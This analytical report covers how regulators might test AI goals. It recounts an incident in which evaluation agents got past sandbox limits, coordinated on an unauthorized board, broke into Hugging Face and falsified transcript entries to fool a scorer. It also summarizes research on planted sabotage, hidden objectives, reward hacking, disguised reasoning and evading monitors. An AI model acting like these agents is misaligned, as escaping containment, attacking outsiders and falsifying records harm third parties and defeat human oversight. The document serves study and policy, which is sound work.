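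*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the research organization METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

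Milder failures did come first. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that tried to get around its lack of internet access on 8 May, during training, and failed. That was 64 days before the intrusion began. Staff then had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance |
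| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and its message board, but on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal software service, causing an outage | Staff discovered that agents had administrator access, removed it and rebuilt the service; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, after an alert about other activity |

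Less serious failures did appear before the Hugging Face intrusion, as expected on the early-warning view, but these warnings didn't prevent it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. A regulator could have acted on them only if OpenAI had been required to report them.

In early July, staff closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Within about a day of the restart, agents found another route and set up a new board. The repair blocked one way of misbehaving, but the model had trained while the first board existed, and it still tended to look for such routes.

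OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It was already monitoring many training runs and most internal coding work this way, but not these evaluations. The claim is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the monitors had caught something OpenAI didn't already know about, because OpenAI improved them after studying the incident.

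OpenAI has since required this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. These changes address the failures in the table, including the lack of clear authority to stop a run, but a description of them can't show how well they work.

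Limits on access worked only partly. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but it had left the agents a connection to a service for installing software, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in that service. A cap on harm "whatever the goal" therefore works only if the system can't defeat it. Limits are probably the strongest part of the opposing view, since they don't require anyone to know what a system is aiming at. But stricter limits make a system less useful, and the agents had that connection because they needed it for their work.

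Luck may also have limited the harm. METR found that many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and it doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI says its customers' data wasn't affected, but the agents had obtained some of Hugging Face's internal data and private code.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees but adds that it "might be the last one we get". METR's findings give this concern some support. Agents worked on ways to make the records of their actions misleading, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries. The false entries it found were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says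 the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. But a false record could also mislead a human investigator, so future warnings may be harder to see.

### A wrong goal, a badly set task or poor containment

Each of these explanations accounts for part of what happened. One is that the tasks were badly set, since many had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the agents had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation problem.

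METR found that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified flaw, and that agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part and called it unethical. The impossibility of the task doesn't explain why an agent attacked another company instead of giving up.

Poor containment let the agents reach Hugging Face, and a lack of monitoring let them continue for days, but neither explains why they tried.

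This leaves the possibility of a wrong goal. "Solve the task as instructed" and "get the scorer to pass me" usually call for similar actions when a task is solvable. An impossible task is a trigger condition under which they call for different actions, because only the second goal gives an agent a reason to continue. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the later effort couldn't have raised their scores.

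OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, while METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Both accounts fit an agent that prioritizes its score over its instructions. But some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit a simple goal of passing. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze the transcripts, and warns that this may have produced errors or too charitable a picture.

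Even if the goal was wrong, this may be specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, because OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. The unauthorized communication is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization. OpenAI believes it began as a generalization from training in which agents were allowed to work together, although later training reinforced it.

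The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior. METR's inquiry didn't cover this. OpenAI's inquiry did, and found that agents had probed their surroundings for forbidden routes increasingly often during one of the research model's training runs. A regulator could have used this trend as evidence about the model before the intrusion, but OpenAI found it only when it reviewed the training records afterwards.

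## Whether current science can identify a model's goal

METR and OpenAI both studied the agents that broke into Hugging Face but gave different accounts of the agents' goals. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system would usually have less evidence, because there would be no incident to study yet.

A usable test of goals needs a definition of "goal" that applies to a neural network, a way to measure whether a model has a given goal, and known error rates. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) uses a behavioral definition close to that of Shah and colleagues, in which a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict how it tends to act. This definition makes claims about goals testable, but several goals may predict the observed behavior equally well.

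Another option is to define a goal as something inside the network that steers its actions. This definition is harder to apply because different components can fit different goals, as they did in the CoinRun agent. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay about catching misaligned models, concedes that some information is lost when a high-level concept like "goal" is used to describe a model's complex internals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think researchers don't yet understand internals well enough to use them for rigorous safety evaluations.

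A test for wrong goals can be judged by its detection rate, the share of models with a wrong goal that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound models that it flags. To measure either rate, researchers need models whose goals they already know, so they often plant a goal in a model and see whether somebody else can find it.

### Why many goals fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. A basic difficulty is that many different rewards can make the same observed behavior optimal, as Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

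Suppose a robot stands at the left end of a corridor four squares long. It has three moves, and on each one it can go left, go right or stay where it is. A parcel desk and a battery charger share the square at the right-hand end. The robot goes right three times. An observer might consider these explanations:

| Possible reward | Most the robot could earn | What it earns by going right three times |
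|---|---|---|
| 1 for ending at the parcel desk | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for ending at the charger | 1 | 1 |
| 100 for ending at the charger | 100 | 100 |
| 1 for each step to the right | 3 | 3 |
| 0 whatever it does | 0 | 0 |

The robot's behavior is optimal under all five rewards, so observing it can't rule out any of them, even if the trial is repeated a thousand times.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes why observed behavior doesn't identify a unique reward. A constant reward makes every behavior optimal, rescaling a reward doesn't change which behavior is best, and two substantively different rewards can both make the observed behavior optimal. The first two matter little to a regulator, because a constant reward predicts nothing and a rescaled reward predicts the same conduct. The third matters because the two rewards can predict different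 conduct when circumstances change. For example, a robot that takes parcels to a desk with a charger beside it could be pursuing either the desk or the charger. If it is pursuing the charger, it will abandon the parcels when someone moves the charger.

An observer can test this by moving the charger to the left end and starting the robot on one of the middle squares. If the robot goes to the charger, its reward can't be for reaching the desk or for moving right. This is how the researchers found the problem in CoinRun. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, in favorable conditions, this method can recover an agent's reward up to a constant. This result covers agents that favor better actions but keep some randomness in their choices. The observer can watch such an agent pursue the same reward either in sufficiently different environments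 or under two different discount factors, which set how much the agent values later rewards.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that identifying a single reward is often unnecessary, because all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. If every goal that fits the evidence leads to safe behavior wherever people will use the system, the regulator doesn't need to know which goal is correct. But the regulator still has to know where people will use the system and which goals are plausible, and a misgeneralized goal is usually one that nobody considered.

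### When the agent may also be irrational

Cao and colleagues' result depends on knowing how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers the case where this is unknown. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its argument doesn't depend on the agent being human.

They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy π, a rule for choosing actions. The observer sees the policy and has to find a pair for which

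p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward at all, some planner satisfies this equation. Let −p be the planner that does with each reward what p would do with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

When a robot heads for the charger, three explanations fit everything it does equally well. It may have the goal of reaching the charger and be good at achieving its goals, it may have the goal of avoiding the charger and be perfectly bad at achieving them, or it may have no goal and follow a fixed rule.

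More observation can't identify the goal, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify it either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that absurd pairs, such as "wants nothing and follows this rule", are among the simplest that fit, and that the opposite reward with the opposite planner is about as simple as the sensible explanation. These arguments are partly informal and depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language. They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about the agent's rationality that no amount of observation can supply.

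Someone who only wants to predict the robot's behavior can ignore the perfectly incompetent robot, because it acts exactly like the competent one. The two would behave differently if a developer improved the robot's planning without changing its reward. The robot whose reward favors reaching the charger would still go there, but the one whose reward favors avoiding it would now avoid it. This difference matters for AI systems because developers keep making them more capable.

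Even in ordinary failures, it is often hard to tell what goal a model was pursuing. When a coding agent deletes the wrong file, it may have made a mistake on the assigned task or successfully pursued a different goal. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that behavioral tests do not clearly distinguish errors from intentional bad behavior.

### The UK government's tests for sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tried to measure directly whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls finding out whether a model will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do.

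In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Their scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether a user was present. In one scenario, the model might have to write training data that would make an AI less inclined to preserve itself, and a model that objected could quietly do the work badly. Another AI model played the user and produced the results of the tested model's actions.

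Souly and colleagues confirmed no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small share of the transcripts, but people who reviewed some of these judged every one to be a false alarm. In most, the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The reviewers' best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario, although they couldn't completely rule out sabotage. They relied on judgment to decide whether the models had pursued the right goal poorly or another goal well, which is the choice Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

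The tests did show that Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 version often refused to help, and sometimes said that a model's self-preservation could be valid and worth keeping. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text describing the study's scenarios. Open refusals are much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researcher can see them.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a second round with 297 scenarios and four newer models: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Again, no model started any sabotage, and refusals had almost disappeared in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. According to the full report by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, all four models left some tasks partly unfinished. If the scenarios had been a random sample of real research tasks, the 3/p rule would put the sabotage rate below about 1 percent. But UK AISI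 wrote them to cover particular risks, and a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of getting away with it could pass them all. Souly and colleagues had said the same of their earlier tests.

The second round added a test in which the model inherited a task from an agent that had already begun to sabotage it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. These figures are hard to interpret because a model may be continuing a pattern in the text without any aim of its own, and UK AISI says the link between continuing sabotage and starting it is unclear. Kirk and colleagues also found that Opus 4.7 was notably more likely to raise the possibility of a test, so its result may reflect evaluation awareness.

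Other tests have found sabotage. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified the labels that AI monitoring relies on. UK AISI's results cover only its own scenarios and models, so they don't show that current models never sabotage their work.

### What models say they would do

An easier way to measure a propensity is to describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are weak evidence of how an agent built on that model would act.

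A model could face the same situation in a questionnaire or while working as an agent. In the questionnaire, it reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then it is asked whether it would. A working agent would receive a stream of lunch plans, office chat, policy documents and file listings, with the news of its replacement somewhere in one cheerful email. It would have to notice the email, work out what it meant and think of copying itself without being prompted. Relying on the questionnaire also means assuming that the model can predict its own behavior and will report it accurately.

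Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say it is still unclear whether questionnaire answers carry over to agents. But whoever wants to use the answers should have to show that they do. A regulator who accepted them would be relying on the model's self-reports. This criticism largely doesn't apply to UK AISI's tests, because the tested models had tools and carried out long tasks, though in a simulated company.

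### Searching for planted goals

An auditor may be able to learn more from a model's training data and internals than from its behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by training a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to keep that objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

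Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how AI agents performed at the same game in 2025. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which extract information from a network's internal activity. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Success depended heavily on access to the training data and the model's internals. Similarly, in another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

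In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to audit, because one hidden objective is a small sample. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations on AI safety. They planted each behavior in some models by training on documents that described it, and in others by training on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. An AI investigator questioned each model, made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and succeeded if any guess was right.

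The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the audited models. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest.

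Interpretability tools were of limited help. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the more effective training against confessing. The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. For example, one model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A tool detected internal activity related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

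These results are less favorable to interpretability than Anthropic's earlier ones, and either the models or the investigators may explain the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the investigator, so a stronger one would probably do better. Their results still suggest that a tool that works on one kind of model may fail on another.

One of their successes is relevant to failures that tests miss. The planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. An investigator using ordinary conversation rarely found this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked there. The investigator followed up on this and, without having to guess the trigger, identified the behavior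 in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

Human auditors can do better still. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for the harmless models.

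The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when the results were averaged over thousands of transcripts. The human found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

Five models are too few to establish error rates. A method that detects only 37 percent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5 percent of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78 percent of harmless models would clear two out of two about as often. Treutlein and colleagues also did not try to hide the sabotage, and they name concealment as what to test next.

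### Whether planted goals resemble accidental ones

Detection rates for planted goals may be higher than the rates for misgeneralized goals, which nobody planted and which a regulator would need to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a short, narrow round of extra training changes a small, readable part of a network, which may make a planted behavior easier to find than one that developed gradually. A planted behavior also has a one-sentence description, so the auditor knows there is an answer to look for. The misgeneralized goal "go right" is just as simple, but a goal learned from a vast and varied training run may be a loose collection of habits with no such description.

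Searching the training data is also less likely to reveal a goal that nobody planted. If a model was trained on documents about its secret loyalty, an auditor who searches the data may find them, but CoinRun's training levels contain no record of the wrong goal. At most, an attentive auditor would notice that the coin is always at the right-hand end, which doesn't show whether the agent learned to get the coin or to go right. The data for a large language model must contain an enormous number of such coincidences, most of them probably harmless.

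Accidental goals may also be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained their models not to confess, whereas a model with an accidental goal may have no tendency to hide it. For example, the CoinRun agent did not hide where it was going.

To settle whether current science can identify a model's goal, researchers would need a set of real accidental goals in capable models, and they don't have one. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, says that studies haven't shown that any deployed frontier model has a lasting objective incompatible with human control. *Putting up Bumpers* goes further and says that Anthropic had seen essentially no natural misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. That essay dates from the time of Claude 3.7, and its evidence leaves out any misalignment that had escaped every test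 and not yet caused visible trouble.

The essay is more cautious about planted models. It recommends having one group of researchers build misaligned models that try to get past all of a company's checks. The checks are inadequate if the models succeed, but the models' failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many other ways.

### Written reasoning as evidence

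Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal a goal that their actions don't. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, an employee demanded that a saboteur release an AI model without authorization. The saboteur refused, so it would have done well on a test of its behavior. But in its reasoning, it mentioned "my actual hidden goal" and considered that refusing might earn it more freedom to do damage later.

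UK AISI found something similar in Mythos Preview. The model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign in 65 percent of the cases where it continued sabotage and the earlier history contained reasoning about sabotage. An evaluator who read only the output would have missed that reasoning. The figure was only 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI doesn't know why.

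Incriminating reasoning is therefore strong evidence, but its absence is much weaker evidence. CSIS calls written reasoning a fragile tool because recent work by Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide it. Developers could cause this by accident, since retraining a model whose reasoning looks suspicious may remove the words that revealed the problem without fixing the problem itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't rule this out in their log-falsification scenario.

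*Putting up Bumpers* warns that, with any detection method, each round of finding a problem, adjusting the training and trying again slightly favors models that the method can't catch. The essay suggests that thousands of rounds might be safe with many excellent and varied methods, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with two or three methods.

Outsiders also depend on the developer for access to a model's reasoning. Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5, so their finding of no sabotage is weaker evidence for GPT-5 than for the Claude models.

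### What an audit result does to the probability

Suppose that 5 percent of models of a certain kind have a dangerous wrong goal. An audit detects 90 percent of them and also flags 10 percent of sound models. These numbers are purely illustrative, and the detection rate is far better than anything in AuditBench. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
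| Wrong goal | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Intended goal | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 models with a clean audit, 5 have the wrong goal, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model has the wrong goal from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. Of the 140 flagged models, 45 have the wrong goal, so a flag raises that probability to about 32 percent.

Both results are informative. A flag raises the probability that the model has a wrong goal more than sixfold, which justifies investigating further or limiting what the model can access in the meantime. But declaring that every flagged model has a wrong goal would be a mistake about two-thirds of the time. If a second audit with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability would rise to 81 percent, provided the two audits made independent mistakes, but audits that use similar tools probably share many of their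 mistakes.

A clean audit is less reassuring when the detection rate is lower. If the rate were 22.2 percent, the success rate for AuditBench's hardest group, instead of 90 percent, a clean result would lower the probability only from 5 to about 4.4 percent. This comparison is rough because naming a hidden behavior is harder than noticing that something is wrong. AuditBench also provides no false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behavior.

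No one knows the starting probability that a model has a wrong goal, either. If half of all models had a wrong goal, a model flagged by an audit would have a 90 percent chance of having one. If only one in 200 did, the chance would be about 4 percent. Two experts could therefore agree completely about an audit and still disagree about whether the model has a wrong goal, because they assumed different starting probabilities.

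*Putting up Bumpers* proposes making up for unreliable methods by using many of them. It argues that half a dozen, each built to a high standard, should be enough to detect potentially catastrophic misalignment in early systems with roughly human-level skills. If six methods each detected half of the bad models and their errors were independent, all six would miss only one bad model in 64. But if each also flagged 10 percent of sound models, 47 percent of sound models would trigger at least one warning. A developer would have to dismiss many warnings as false, and would have a commercial interest in doing so.

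Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview shows how a developer weighs such evidence. It concludes that the model "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date", but also that the model sometimes takes concerning actions to get around obstacles and that its greater skill makes it better at working around restrictions.

This claim compares the model with earlier ones, and it can be correct even if the assessment would miss many wrong goals. The saboteur audit gives some reason to trust Anthropic's methods, since it used a lighter version of the company's pre-release audit. But it tested overt saboteurs built from Sonnet 4.5, and Mythos Preview is much more capable. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview started no sabotage, but it continued existing sabotage more than twice as often as Opus 4.6 and was far more likely to disguise it.

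Anthropic says its monitoring and alignment assessment have improved since Opus 4.6. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It doesn't believe these errors pose significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but it says the same standard of rigor wouldn't be enough for more capable models.

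## What an enforceable rule about goals could ask for

Anthropic could weigh mixed evidence about Mythos Preview and release the model on its own judgment. But a regulator that wanted to fine a company or block a release because of a model's goal would have to defend its judgment about that goal if the company disputed it. Opponents of motive-level requirements argue that no regulator could do this with current science.

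### The unenforceability argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A binding rule needs a test that the regulator and the company can both run, with known error rates and results that the company can challenge.
2. No such test of a model's goal exists.
3. So companies would ignore a motive-level requirement or comply with it only on paper, or regulators would enforce it arbitrarily.

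Premise 1 is about fairness. A company needs to know before release whether its product is legal, and a court needs some way to tell whether the regulator made a mistake. Similarly, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges assessing expert testimony to consider, among other things, whether the expert's method is testable and how often it gives wrong answers.

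Audits of goals are far from meeting this standard. With the best tool in AuditBench, the investigator found the hidden behavior in 58 percent of runs. If the chance were the same for every model, two investigators who each ran the tool once on the same model would disagree about 49 percent of the time (2 × 0.58 × 0.42). A judge would have little basis for choosing between them unless the one who found something could demonstrate it in court.

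The UK AI Security Institute's public warnings in late 2026 support premise 2. Its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and he cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Infobae, citing The Decoder, reports that the institute also warned UK legislators that the ability to oversee AI systems is improving too slowly compared with the systems themselves.

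Two days after the letter, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stated that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers can't yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. The institute's pre-release tests suggest that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If so, behavior-only rules also become less reliable, because they depend on monitoring to catch what tests miss.

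These warnings concern safety techniques and oversight in general, not tests of goals. Inc. Russia notes that the letter's writers don't know when or how much AI development will accelerate, and that many of their figures come from developers' own estimates. But the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested several leading models, so it would probably know of a reliable test of goals if one existed.

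If premise 2 is right, the predicted results are plausible. A company could declare that its model pursues only its assigned task, and nobody could prove otherwise. A regulator that knew this might never bring a case. If it did, the outcome might depend on how common its officials assumed wrong goals were, because that assumption strongly affects what an audit result means.

The argument therefore defeats pass-or-fail rules about goals, but premise 1 is too strong as a claim about all binding rules. Behavioral tests of AI models don't fully meet its standard either. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that safety institutes in different countries use different assessments, and that some people therefore reject the assessments as a basis for calling a model safe or unsafe. Yet the UK institute found more than 62,000 harmful behaviors in 1.8 million attempts to break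 the safeguards of 22 models. When a model gives dangerous help, that is good evidence of a failure even if nobody knows the test's error rate.

Courts also enforce many duties that don't depend on a scientific test of the product. Companies have to keep accurate records, report accidents and let inspectors in. A rule about goals could work the same way:

> The provider shall investigate whether the system pursues a goal other than its declared task, keep records of the investigation, and report any evidence of such a goal.

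A regulator can enforce this rule without knowing the system's goal, because the provider breaks it by failing to investigate, keep records or report. But a provider can comply fully and still release a system with a wrong goal. The rule's value depends on what it requires the provider to do and who checks the results.

### Propensities in the EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is already a text of this kind. It applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the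 Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

Samwald and colleagues list ten propensities as possible sources of risk, starting with "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values". The others include a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", "lack of performance reliability", "lawlessness", "harmful resistance to goal modification" and "colluding" with other AI systems. The Code defines propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", so even misalignment counts as a behavioural tendency. Under this definition, the CoinRun agent has a propensity to run right, whether or not it has an internal goal of doing so.

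The Code requires signatories to evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances include the tools and access it has). Because of the "and/or", the requirement doesn't strictly oblige them to test propensities. But a company that ignored propensities would have difficulty complying with other parts of the Code, which require it to analyze the risk of losing control of the model and name misalignment as a possible cause. The evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, which helps find misgeneralized goals that a fixed list of tests can easily miss.

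Propensities have a smaller role when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and the tiers "may additionally incorporate" propensities. The company can use other criteria for some risks, but not for loss of control or the three other risks that the Code singles out.

It makes sense to start with capabilities because they are easier to measure, and a model that can't break into a computer network won't do so whatever its goal is. But tiers based only on capability would group together two models that are equally good at finding software flaws, even if one stays in its sandbox and the other tries to escape. The company must still consider its other findings before it accepts the risk, but it doesn't have to set a limit in advance on how often a model may try to escape.

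The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and conduct its own evaluations of a model, including by requesting access to source code. It can require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

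The fines are for breaking duties such as assessing and reducing serious risks, or for refusing information or access. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove what a model's goal is. It can ask a company that found signs of misalignment why it considered the risk acceptable.

A company could choose tests it expects to pass and set lenient limits, which would let it comply without making its model safer. The Code makes this harder by requiring a safety margin for uncertain evaluations. Companies must also give the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five samples would rarely reveal an uncommon failure, but they would let officials see what a test involved. Compliance requires staff time, evaluations and outside experts, and the Code lets smaller companies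 provide less detailed reports.

### Reporting deception under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. They must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

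One kind of incident that must be reported is when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The duty doesn't cover deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through one of several listed kinds of harm.

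A developer can assess whether a model was "deceptive" by checking whether it disabled a monitor, falsified a log or gave a false account of its actions, even though the word sounds like a claim about motive. Objective legal standards already work in a similar way, ascribing intentions from conduct.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows where disputes could arise. OpenAI hadn't designed the evaluation to make the agents deceive anyone, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. But the false entries that METR found were mostly attempts to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether fooling a scorer counts as deceiving the developer. The company could also argue that small false entries didn't materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

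California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, which can defend themselves in court. Filing a report is cheap compared with training a model, but finding incidents costs more than filing the report. The law's main weakness as a rule about goals is that a developer that monitors its models closely will find more deception to report than one that hardly looks, so the careless developer may appear safer. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor.

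*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the United Kingdom's framework for advanced AI. They include the absence of mandatory incident reporting and insufficient protection for whistleblowers, who might reveal incidents that a company noticed but decided not to report.

### What regulators did about cars that cheated

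The Volkswagen scandal is a useful precedent because regulators had a rule about performance, and cars passed the test for it but performed differently on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software recognized a test from information such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched the official test, the car ran its emission controls fully. On the road it could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

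Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They didn't need to read the software or know why anyone had written it. Their results gave regulators a reason to question the company, which eventually admitted what the software did.

Regulators have responded to this problem by banning defeat devices, requiring manufacturers to disclose how their control software works, and testing cars on the road.

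The ban on defeat devices is older than the emissions scandal, so it wasn't enough by itself. US rules define a defeat device as a part of the control system that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect. There are exceptions, including for conditions that the official test substantially covers and for protecting the vehicle from damage. The definition depends on what the device does, regardless of why an engineer added it.

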